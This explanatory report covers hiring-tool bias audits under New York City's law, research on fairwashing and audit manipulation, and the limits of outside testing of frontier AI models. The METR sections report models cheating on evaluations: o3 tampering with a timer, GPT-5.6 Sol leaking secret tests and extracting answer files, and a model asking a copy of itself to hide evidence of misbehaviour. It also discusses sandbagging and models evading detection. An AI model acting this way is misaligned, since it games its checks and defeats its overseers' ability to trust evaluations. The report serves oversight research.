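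Even the audits that exist are hard to find and use. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per search. When they thought they had found an audit, they were right only 31% of the time, because large companies' sites are full of similar-looking privacy notices and diversity reports. One employer posted an audit along with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). Some supposed notices told applicants that the company didn't rely solely on such tools, which alone doesn't exempt it from the law. None of the audit reports explained the figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

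Earlier reports can also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often post each new audit at the previous one's web address, overwriting it. The rule requires a summary of only the most recent audit, so checking whether a tool has become fairer from one year to the next depends on outsiders having saved the earlier version.

### Why the published ratios look so good

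The 18 audits in the Cornell study included 13 different reports, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. Wright and colleagues believed the rule required each employer to publish its own report, but under the department's notice, several employers may rely on the same audit. Of the 386 impact ratios in those 13 reports, only nine were below 0.8.

Interviews with people who work in the audit business cast doubt on one possible explanation, that the tools are mostly fair by this measure. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Audit workers told them that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, Wright and colleagues report. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

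This is testimony from a small group, not a count. Auditors have a commercial reason to think tools need auditing, and not every auditor the researchers approached agreed to talk. Still, those who did had seen unpublished results that outside researchers had not. If employers tend to post good results and withhold bad ones, the auditors' experience and the published ratios could both be accurate.

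Employers have a clear motive to withhold a bad result. A plaintiff could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, and complying with the city's law doesn't protect the employer from such a suit. An employer that doesn't post its audit faces at most a daily fine, and only if the department notices. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it that not posting carries less financial risk. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, then took it down before the Cornell study began. It didn't reply to the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

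Like selective posting, pooling can make the published figures look better, as the example of employers A and B shows. Missing data can do the same. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, while another 60 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool selected only six of them, the true rate for women would be 51 out of 160, or about 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. A reader can't rule out even this extreme case, because the published summary needs to give only the number of people in the unknown group, not how many of them the tool selected. The department also forbids employers to infer the missing data on sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data.

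Employers' reports often omit the smallest groups. In the reports covered by the Cornell study, employers used the 2% exception to leave out about a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The exception has a sensible purpose, since a ratio based on a handful of people can vary widely. However, pooling several years of data for those groups might have given applicants more information than leaving the ratios out.

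Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed widely about who should count as a legitimate auditor. Data was hard to get partly because the law places the audit duty on the employer, while the vendor usually holds the training data and the details of how the tool works. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded from the same research that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer.

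### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, tested the complaint system and repeated one of the department's reviews.

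That review covered 32 companies. The department had found one instance of non-compliance among them, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

The 17 were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 companies weren't a random sample, because they came from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had already published audits. The exercise therefore tested how well the department could read an audit and didn't cover employers that had posted none.

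The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. One reason may be the city's public hotline, 311. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to it never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants also have little basis for a complaint if they don't know that software has assessed them, or can't tell whether the law covers it.

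The department had a formal workbook for investigations and an arrangement to get expert advice from the city's technology office, but it used neither when it assessed the 32 companies.

It's less clear how far the department could have enforced the law without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law permits proactive enforcement. The law's text at least partly supports Timko and Schmidt, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation without requiring a complaint. But it doesn't set out any procedure for inspecting employers' tools.

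The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking of cases and more use of outside expertise. It also agreed to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would let it see more of the software than the posted tables show.

But the department declined to research why people complain so rarely, set up a way to find violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because a department that waits for complaints, through a hotline that misdirects most of them, would have little evidence even if non-compliance were common.

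Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in 2026, arriving from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was among its early concerns. The firm advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools.

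These changes make enforcement more likely, although many of the department's stated priorities, such as personalised pricing and subscription cancellation, have nothing to do with hiring. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still warning employers in August not to mistake limited enforcement for low risk, and said only that enforcement could tighten if the department followed the Comptroller's advice. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including AEDTs, affect employees.

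### The case for the law

Despite its flaws, the law has led to the publication of figures that vendors had kept private. By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues could assemble 116 audits into a dataset and compare tools, auditors and years. They could criticize missing data and opaque pooling only because employers had to publish audit figures.

The law may also have changed what some employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. This effect is plausible, but a count of posted audits would miss it because an employer that stops using its tool has no audit to post.

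The evidence for it is thin, though, and giving up a tool doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer. The recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software was, or less. Employers don't have to publish selection rates for decisions made without an AEDT, so nobody can compare the two. Wright and colleagues accept this and suggest that a better law would require employers to report on those decisions too.

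Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires only disclosure and written notice, not a bias audit. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's own bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers an incentive, absent from New York's law, to test their tools.

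## Can a system look fair to an auditor and treat people differently in use?

Pooled data can make a hiring tool look fairer than it is, even when every figure in the published table is correct. In fairwashing, by contrast, the evidence the auditor sees doesn't match how the system treats people. Computer scientists have found that an auditor's ability to detect fairwashing depends mostly on having evidence that the auditee didn't supply.

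The term "fairwashing" goes back to *Fairwashing* (2019) by Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, which warns that explanations of a model can mislead. Many models are too complicated for anyone to read, so a company may offer a simpler stand-in, such as a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of the model's decisions. Many different lists do this about equally well, so a dishonest company could show the auditor the one that looks fairest.

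To test the idea, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a complex model on American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. They then searched for rule lists that closely matched the model's decisions but were fairer. The best one matched 91% of the decisions and had a gap of less than 6 points. The method worked less well on data about criminal reoffending, where the best list cut a 17-point gap to 8 points but matched only 75% of the decisions, so an auditor who compared the two would have found a mismatch in a quarter of cases.

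### Why one source of evidence isn't enough

In that experiment, only the explanation was misleading, and the model was unchanged. Later researchers considered a company that gives auditors different answers than it gives users.

Suppose a regulator tests a hiring tool through an interface that the vendor built for audits. The vendor can tell which queries come from the regulator and knows how the regulator will measure fairness. It returns the tool's real answers unless they would fail the test, in which case it substitutes answers that pass. The regulator sees only what the vendor returns and has nothing to compare it with. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues conclude in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that such an audit establishes only that the interface complies. Sending more queries doesn't help, because the vendor can falsify those answers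 too.

The argument assumes that the vendor recognises the auditor's queries and that the auditor knows nothing else about the tool. An auditor who can pose as an ordinary user is in a better position. The paper also gives a formula for how much manipulation it takes to blind a single-source auditor. As printed, the formula always produces a negative number, but the basic argument doesn't depend on it.

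A vendor may need to change only a few answers to pass an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider 400 test queries, half from each of two groups, with a gap in selection rates one percentage point above the auditor's limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point (1/200), so two changes are enough. Hiding an excess of 20 points would take 40 changes. An unbalanced test set can reduce that number. If only 50 of the 400 applicants were women, each changed answer for a woman would move the women's rate by two points, so ten changes would hide the same 20-point excess.

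### Checking answers against a second source

A company that falsifies its answers risks being caught if the auditor can see some of the tool's real decisions. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues propose that the auditor compare answers from the audit interface with data from a source the company doesn't control. The two needn't match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the company were honest.

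In a hypothetical hiring audit, an auditor submits 4,000 CVs, half from men and half from women. In normal use, the tool would recommend 1,000 of the men (50%) and 600 of the women (30%), for an impact ratio of 0.60. On the audit interface, the vendor changes 400 of the women's rejections to recommendations, which raises the ratio to 1.0. But 100 of the CVs, chosen at random, come from real job applicants, and their employers have shown the auditor what the tool recommended at the time. These records match what the tool would now recommend in normal use 95% of the time, because some of the CVs have changed.

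With an honest vendor, the auditor would expect about five mismatches in 100. This vendor has changed 10% of its answers, so the auditor should expect about 14.

To turn this into a test, let *N* be the number of cases the auditor cross-checks, *p* the accuracy of the second source, *q* = 1 − *p* its error rate, and *γ* the share of answers the company has changed. Each case has a probability *q* of producing a mismatch if the company is honest, and *γp* + (1 − *γ*)*q* if it isn't. The auditor chooses *α*, the acceptable risk of accusing an honest company, which is 5% here. *I*₀ is the smallest number for which an honest company would produce *I*₀ mismatches or fewer with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. The auditor accuses the company if there are more than *I*₀. The probability of catching a dishonest company is then

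1 − *F*(*I*₀),

where *F*(*I*₀) is the binomial probability of *I*₀ or fewer mismatches in *N* cases at the dishonest company's mismatch rate.

| Answers changed | Impact ratio shown to auditor | Cases cross-checked | Expected mismatches | Mismatches that trigger an accusation | Chance of an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 3% |
| 10% | 1.00 | 100 | 14 | 10 | 91% |
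| 5% | 0.80 | 100 | 9.5 | 10 | 48% |
| 5% | 0.80 | 400 | 38 | 28 | 97% |

A vendor that changes only enough answers to reach the four-fifths line is much harder to catch, but the auditor can solve this with more cross-checks. Detection also depends on how accurate the second source is. If the employers' records were only 80% accurate, the auditor's chance of catching the vendor in the second row would drop from 91% to about 36%.

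The auditor must also get the error rate from a source other than the company. If the company could persuade the auditor that 14% of records are normally wrong, 14 mismatches would look like ordinary errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company with this kind of influence can always hide its manipulation.

A simulation on census data tested the method with a model that selected women at 0.24 times the rate of men. The simulated company had to change 32% of the women's rejections to raise that ratio above 0.8. The auditor caught it 70% of the time, using 127 cross-checks in a total of 750 queries and guessing gender from French first names with 94.2% accuracy. The formula gives almost 100% for the same figures. The simulated rate may be lower because the company changed only women's rejections, so less than 32% of all the answers were false. When the company chose more carefully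 which rejections to change, detection fell to 37%. The simulation therefore supports the principle more than it supports any particular number of checks.

In hiring audits, the hardest part is probably finding a second source to check the company's data against. Anyone can open a social media app and compare what it shows with the data the company gives researchers, but a rejected applicant rarely learns what the software recommended. An auditor would need help from employers, who may have reasons not to give it.

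### Using secret test questions

An auditor who can't observe real decisions may still have test cases with known correct answers, a situation studied in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). Changing answers to look fair tends to make them less accurate, so too many errors would be suspicious.

Checking a company's answers against what the auditor expects provably gives no protection if the company knows those expectations. The company can then choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass. Such answers must exist, since otherwise the auditor could condemn any company without testing it. Because companies can see a public benchmark, it is a poor basis for this check.

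If the test cases stay secret, the chance of detecting manipulation depends on the number of queries, *τ* and *δ*. *τ* is the largest error the auditor will accept, and *δ* is the distance between the correct answers and the nearest set of answers that treats both groups equally. If *δ* is zero, the correct answers already treat both groups equally, and the auditor has no chance of detecting manipulation. If *δ* equals *τ*, detection is certain. The proof assumes that honest companies always stay within *τ*, that dishonest ones change as few answers as possible, and that every model within *τ* is equally likely. The last assumption reflects the auditor's ignorance and may be far from the truth.

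The experiments used employment data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. Simulated companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, often the entire original gap. The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 test cases. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, the amount a company could hide shrank to zero as the number of test cases grew. In the other three set-ups it never reached zero, because honest models also made many errors, which made dishonest ones hard to tell apart from them. Hiring is likely to be one of the harder tasks because, unlike with smiles, people can't agree on which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

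Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues also calculate what happens when an auditor plants queries whose true answers it already knows. If 20 of the 400 queries are planted and the company can't recognise them, a company that changes two answers has a 10% chance of altering at least one planted query's answer. If it changes 40, the chance is 88%.

Their protocol forces a dishonest company to falsify many more answers, because the company doesn't know which ones will count. The company must first answer a much larger pool of queries and send the auditor a digital fingerprint of the results. The auditor then looks up the answers it wants by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from a database's owner which entries someone reads. But the company could still run a separate, fairer model on the whole pool, and the auditor would notice only if it knew some of the real answers.

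Other cryptographic methods let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. These offer strong guarantees, but Godinot and colleagues point out that they usually need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing power. Secure hardware can also protect an audit if the auditor trusts the manufacturer. White-box access removes the need for an audit interface, though the auditor still has to confirm that employers use the same model.

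### Changing the system after the audit

A company could also answer every question truthfully and change its system later. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. In their model, the auditor checks the tool's decisions on *B* people, and the company may afterwards change its decision on anyone else. They prove that a company set on widening the gap in selection rates can increase it by at least

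(*N* − *B*) / *s*,

where *s* is the size of the larger group and *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. If *B* is larger than *N*, the guaranteed increase is zero.

Suppose a tool recommends 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The company could widen the gap by recommending any of the 500 rejected men or rejecting any of the 400 recommended women, so *N* is 900. Even if the auditor checks 200 people and chooses them as well as possible, the gap can grow by (900 − 200) / 1,000, or 70 percentage points, from 10 points to 80.

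This is a worst case, in which the company can reverse any individual decision and wants the widest possible gap. A real vendor is more likely to tolerate bias because removing it costs money. Ordinary models are also less flexible than the worst case assumes. In experiments on student performance, credit and reoffending data, the gap always grew by less than the theoretical bound. With a simple model on the reoffending data, the gap could grow very little once the auditor had checked about 50 people.

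New York's yearly audits could reveal some later changes, because they normally use records of real decisions. But the auditor has to rely on whoever supplies those records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that test samples supplied by an auditee can mislead even when they look representative.

### Documented cases

The proofs show that a company could make a system look fair to an auditor and treat people differently in use, but there is much less evidence that companies have done this. The clearest precedent is Volkswagen, which built cars that detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them.

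The best-documented recent case involving an online platform is Meta's handling of scam ads in Japan, which Reuters reconstructed from internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025). Japanese regulators were using Meta's public Ad Library to judge how well the company was tackling scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. The aim, according to one document, was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later used the tactic in other countries, working from lists of keywords that regulators might search for.

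Meta denies that this was misleading. Its spokesperson said that it removed the ads from both its platforms and the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. If so, the library's search results weren't false. But Meta had removed scam ads most thoroughly where it expected regulators to look, so their searches were a poor guide to the rest of the platform.

The research papers mention other discrepancies, such as those between TikTok's official data service and its public app during the 2024 European elections. A second source is useful for finding such discrepancies, but they can come from error as easily as from deceit.

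None of the incidents in these papers involves hiring software, and the papers document no case of a vendor or employer giving an auditor false answers about a hiring tool. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an auditor with only one source of information wouldn't notice false answers.

### A lawful way to look fair

Vendors also have less reason to cheat if they can influence what an audit covers. New York's rule allows pooling several employers' records, which can turn failing impact ratios into a passing one even when every figure is accurate. A vendor can also commission an audit of only its best product. Falsifying answers may be technically easy, but employees would have to keep it secret, and the company could face a fraud case.

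Under present rules, selective scope is probably more common than falsification in hiring audits. That could change if regulators stopped auditees from choosing which products and data are audited. A vendor with a biased tool could no longer use that choice to look fair lawfully, so it would be more tempted to resort to falsification.

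## Who decides how long and how deeply outsiders may test a frontier model?

Developers of frontier models can also limit what outside evaluators find without falsifying anything. Before a model's release, outsiders can use it only with the developer's permission, so the developer decides which version evaluators get, how many days they have it and what information they receive.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, depends heavily on developers' permission to test their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, which avoids the usual conflict of interest over fees, although companies give it free use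 of their models.

The earliest report on the list covers Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. OpenAI had given early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never received the final version, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. When GPT-4 was already on the market, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing, that ARC would have to test the final version and fine-tune it itself before anyone could reliably judge the model's riskiest abilities.

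In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement online by May 2024, METR wrote that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude" and called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the release, and it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

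### Testing against a release date

METR had only six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. It found that the model did no better than the best public model it had already tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. In February 2025, METR received GPT-4.5 a week before release, and only as an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before training was complete.

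The shortage of time drew wider attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quoted METR's complaint that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected the models to score higher with more work to draw out their abilities.

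According to OpenAI, METR's work took 15 days and used earlier checkpoints and a subset of OpenAI's internal results. METR's report said the work took "only three weeks", which matches OpenAI's figure if OpenAI was counting working days.

METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, meaning that o3 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR expected better results with more effort, so the figure is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

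METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. On one task, speeding up a computation, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. This raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but it might not have been visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

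METR had better terms for GPT-5 in August 2025. It received access four weeks before release and could use an AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. However, METR couldn't check these answers itself, so it had to trust OpenAI.

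Later evaluators didn't always get as much time. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods stated in system cards and evaluators' reports. Chen used an AI model to collect them and spot-checked its work. The list leaves out the many evaluations whose length nobody published, so it can't show what is typical. The table combines some of Chen's entries with what OpenAI and METR reported.

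| Model | Evaluator | Time | Version and materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | ARC | Not stated | Several early versions, no fine-tuning |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints, some internal results |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | Model's reasoning, checklist answers |
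| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers |

Government evaluators have also had little time to test models. The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations.

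Apollo Research tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). It received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time, so it "declined to provide any formal assessment", according to its paper *A Science of Scheming*. The refusal kept Anthropic from citing a hurried result as reassurance, but it didn't delay the launch.

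### GPT-5.6 Sol: good access, no reliable measurement

OpenAI gave METR much more access and information for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and access to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex software for outside assessors and updated answers to a questionnaire about its main safety claims. ARC had tested GPT-4 without the final version or a reliable way to judge the model's capabilities. METR had the final version of Sol but still couldn't produce a measurement it trusted.

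GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

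The model's time horizon then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Suppose a task takes a skilled person 20 hours, and the model passes by finding the answer file. Scoring this as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task without the file, which nobody knows. Scoring it as a success credits the model with 20 hours of work it didn't do. Discarding the attempt avoids both errors but loses evidence about long tasks, which matter most for a highly capable model. It left METR with no data for several of these tasks. METR considered none of the estimates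 robust.

Deeper access would not have solved this problem by itself. A model's reasoning can show that it cheated, but not necessarily whether it could have succeeded without cheating. METR would have had to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, or reword its instructions, since it believes the wording affects how often models cheat. That takes time, so the length of an evaluation still matters, but the immediate obstacle was METR's test suite rather than anything OpenAI had refused to provide.

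METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but it relies less on METR's own measurement than a reader might assume from the phrase "independent external evaluation". OpenAI also had a contractual right to approve METR's text.

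METR mainly tested capabilities, but it also considered whether the model might be dangerously misaligned (pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). OpenAI told METR about some fairly open incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. This somewhat reassured METR, which reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably catch worse ones. By the same logic, a future model that misbehaves less might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators can't settle this with a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

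### What deeper access can reveal

An evaluator with black-box access can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but can't prove that none exists, because there are too many possible inputs to try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the concrete evidence from such tests as valuable, but it is also less useful if the evaluator has an earlier checkpoint, as ARC did, and the company then releases a more capable version.

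Casper and colleagues explain that evaluators with access to a model's internal calculations can use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. An algorithm can follow the gradients towards an input that makes the model fail. Such inputs often look like gibberish, so a person trying plausible requests would be very unlikely to find them. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on an open model, then trying the resulting inputs on the closed ones.

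Internal access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but only in the conversations tried. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor could also check whether a classifier can detect a user's politics from them. If a good classifier can't, the model is less likely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics, though the classifier may have missed something.

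Fine-tuning to expose a model's dormant abilities can take very little data. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safeguards of some language models by training them on a small number of harmful examples. Testers therefore can't learn much from a model's refusal about what someone who stole its weights could do with it.

Access to the developer's documents and staff helps evaluators use their time well. Setting up fine-tuning can take weeks or months of trial and error, and an evaluator with the developer's code and settings can skip much of this. Internal test results let evaluators test what the developer hasn't. They also show how the developer reacted to bad news, which evaluators can't learn from access to the model alone.

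Companies have granted only some of this access. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside evaluators a version of its model without safety filters or training to refuse harmful requests. It did not select the options for unrestricted fine-tuning or direct access to activations and weights. OpenAI let evaluators send more queries than ordinary customers but capped the number. The Chinese company Zhipu AI reported longer access and no cap on queries, but wouldn't name its evaluators. xAI had commissioned no outside testing before release.

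### Can more queries make up for less access?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far an evaluator who can't see a model's internals can compensate with more queries. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how many of the target model's layers a probe could see, how many queries it had and how large it was. Probe size stood for the auditor's computing power.

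The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results across 1,650 simple classifiers. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, like the impact ratio in a hiring audit.

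In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A probe given only the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries it used. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to the last hidden layer another 0.06, and access to the first hidden layer 0.05. Extra queries couldn't replace this access in the second task, so auditors who lack it would need an independent second source.

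The third task is closest to frontier evaluation. Probes had to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score.

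These results suggest that a company unwilling to open the whole model could reveal one layer and give up little. But the probes were trained on lies that the models had been instructed to tell. On other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, probes on two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made this slightly worse, perhaps because the probes picked up quirks of the original lies. An auditor with excellent access could therefore score almost perfectly on a familiar test and still miss the kinds of deception that matter.

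Goyal and colleagues studied only three tasks, two of them on tiny models with synthetic data, and a better probe might extract more information from the same resources. They also varied only how much of a model's internal activity the auditor could read, so their experiments don't measure the value of fine-tuning or internal documents, which are central to Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access. The experiments do support asking for different resources for different questions.

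### The developers' case for deciding access themselves

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also argues that assessors' access should fit the question they are testing. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers as bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer judges which times and depths those are.

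Security is the most serious reason to limit testing. Stolen weights could let criminals or hostile states run a powerful model without safeguards, and even a version with fewer safeguards is risky to share. These risks justify vetting evaluators, monitoring their work and keeping the weights on the company's servers, but not banning deeper tests, many of which evaluators can run without copying anything. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an online interface. For more sensitive work, evaluators could come to the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Some risk remains, since certain internal data could help someone reconstruct the weights, and nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and fully secure. But the risk of theft hardly explains why an approved evaluator gets one week instead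 of four.

To protect intellectual property, the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping training methods from competitors, but confidentiality agreements can protect that interest, and Pymetrics showed its auditors source code on similar terms. It is hard to settle what is necessary, because evaluators can't easily argue for a document they don't know exists. Developers also have a motive the Forum doesn't mention, since deeper access might, as Casper and colleagues note, expose weak performance or poor risk management and lead to embarrassment or lawsuits. If the developer alone defines the minimum, outsiders can't tell whether it withheld information to protect intellectual property or to avoid that exposure.

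There is good reason to vary access according to an assessment's purpose. An assessor who checks the logic of a company's safety argument needs documents more than a special version of the model, while one who tries to break the model's safeguards needs them switched on. The Forum suggests that limited checks may be enough for models far from dangerous capability thresholds. But developers usually judge that distance with their own tests, and an outside evaluator may be there to check those tests. The Forum also recommends a representative version of the model for open-ended testing and says that reviews of a safety argument work best with sufficient time, standards that some past practice has not met.

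These two recommendations can conflict, because a developer may not finish the final version until shortly before release. Evaluators could prepare their tests on earlier checkpoints and repeat the important ones on the final model. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. To allow more testing of the final version, a company would have to postpone the release, at some commercial cost.

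The Forum's last reason is that few organisations can do this work well, and experts who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are scarce. Developers therefore can't commission a full evaluation of every model from every evaluator, and have to set priorities. But scarcity is a poor reason for short notice, because a small team that learns of a model a week before launch has less chance to plan, build new tests or bring in specialists than one that knows the date months ahead.

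## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish?

An evaluator with enough time and access may find something the company would rather keep private. The contract determines whether the evaluator can publish it, and usually gives the company some control over publication. This control takes five main forms, which differ in how much they let the company withhold from readers.

### Five publication terms

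Suppose an evaluator stages 100 attacks on the software a company uses to monitor its AI agents. The software misses 30 of them, and the evaluator concludes that it is too weak to rely on.

| Term | What the company may do | What readers may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of inputs | Forbid the evaluator to reveal material the company supplied | Internal logs and technical details |
| Advance review for accuracy | Read a draft and suggest corrections | Nothing the evaluator insists on keeping |
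| Redaction | Remove passages | The figure of 30, and possibly the conclusion |
| Approval of the whole text | Withhold consent until the wording is acceptable | The conclusion, or its original wording |
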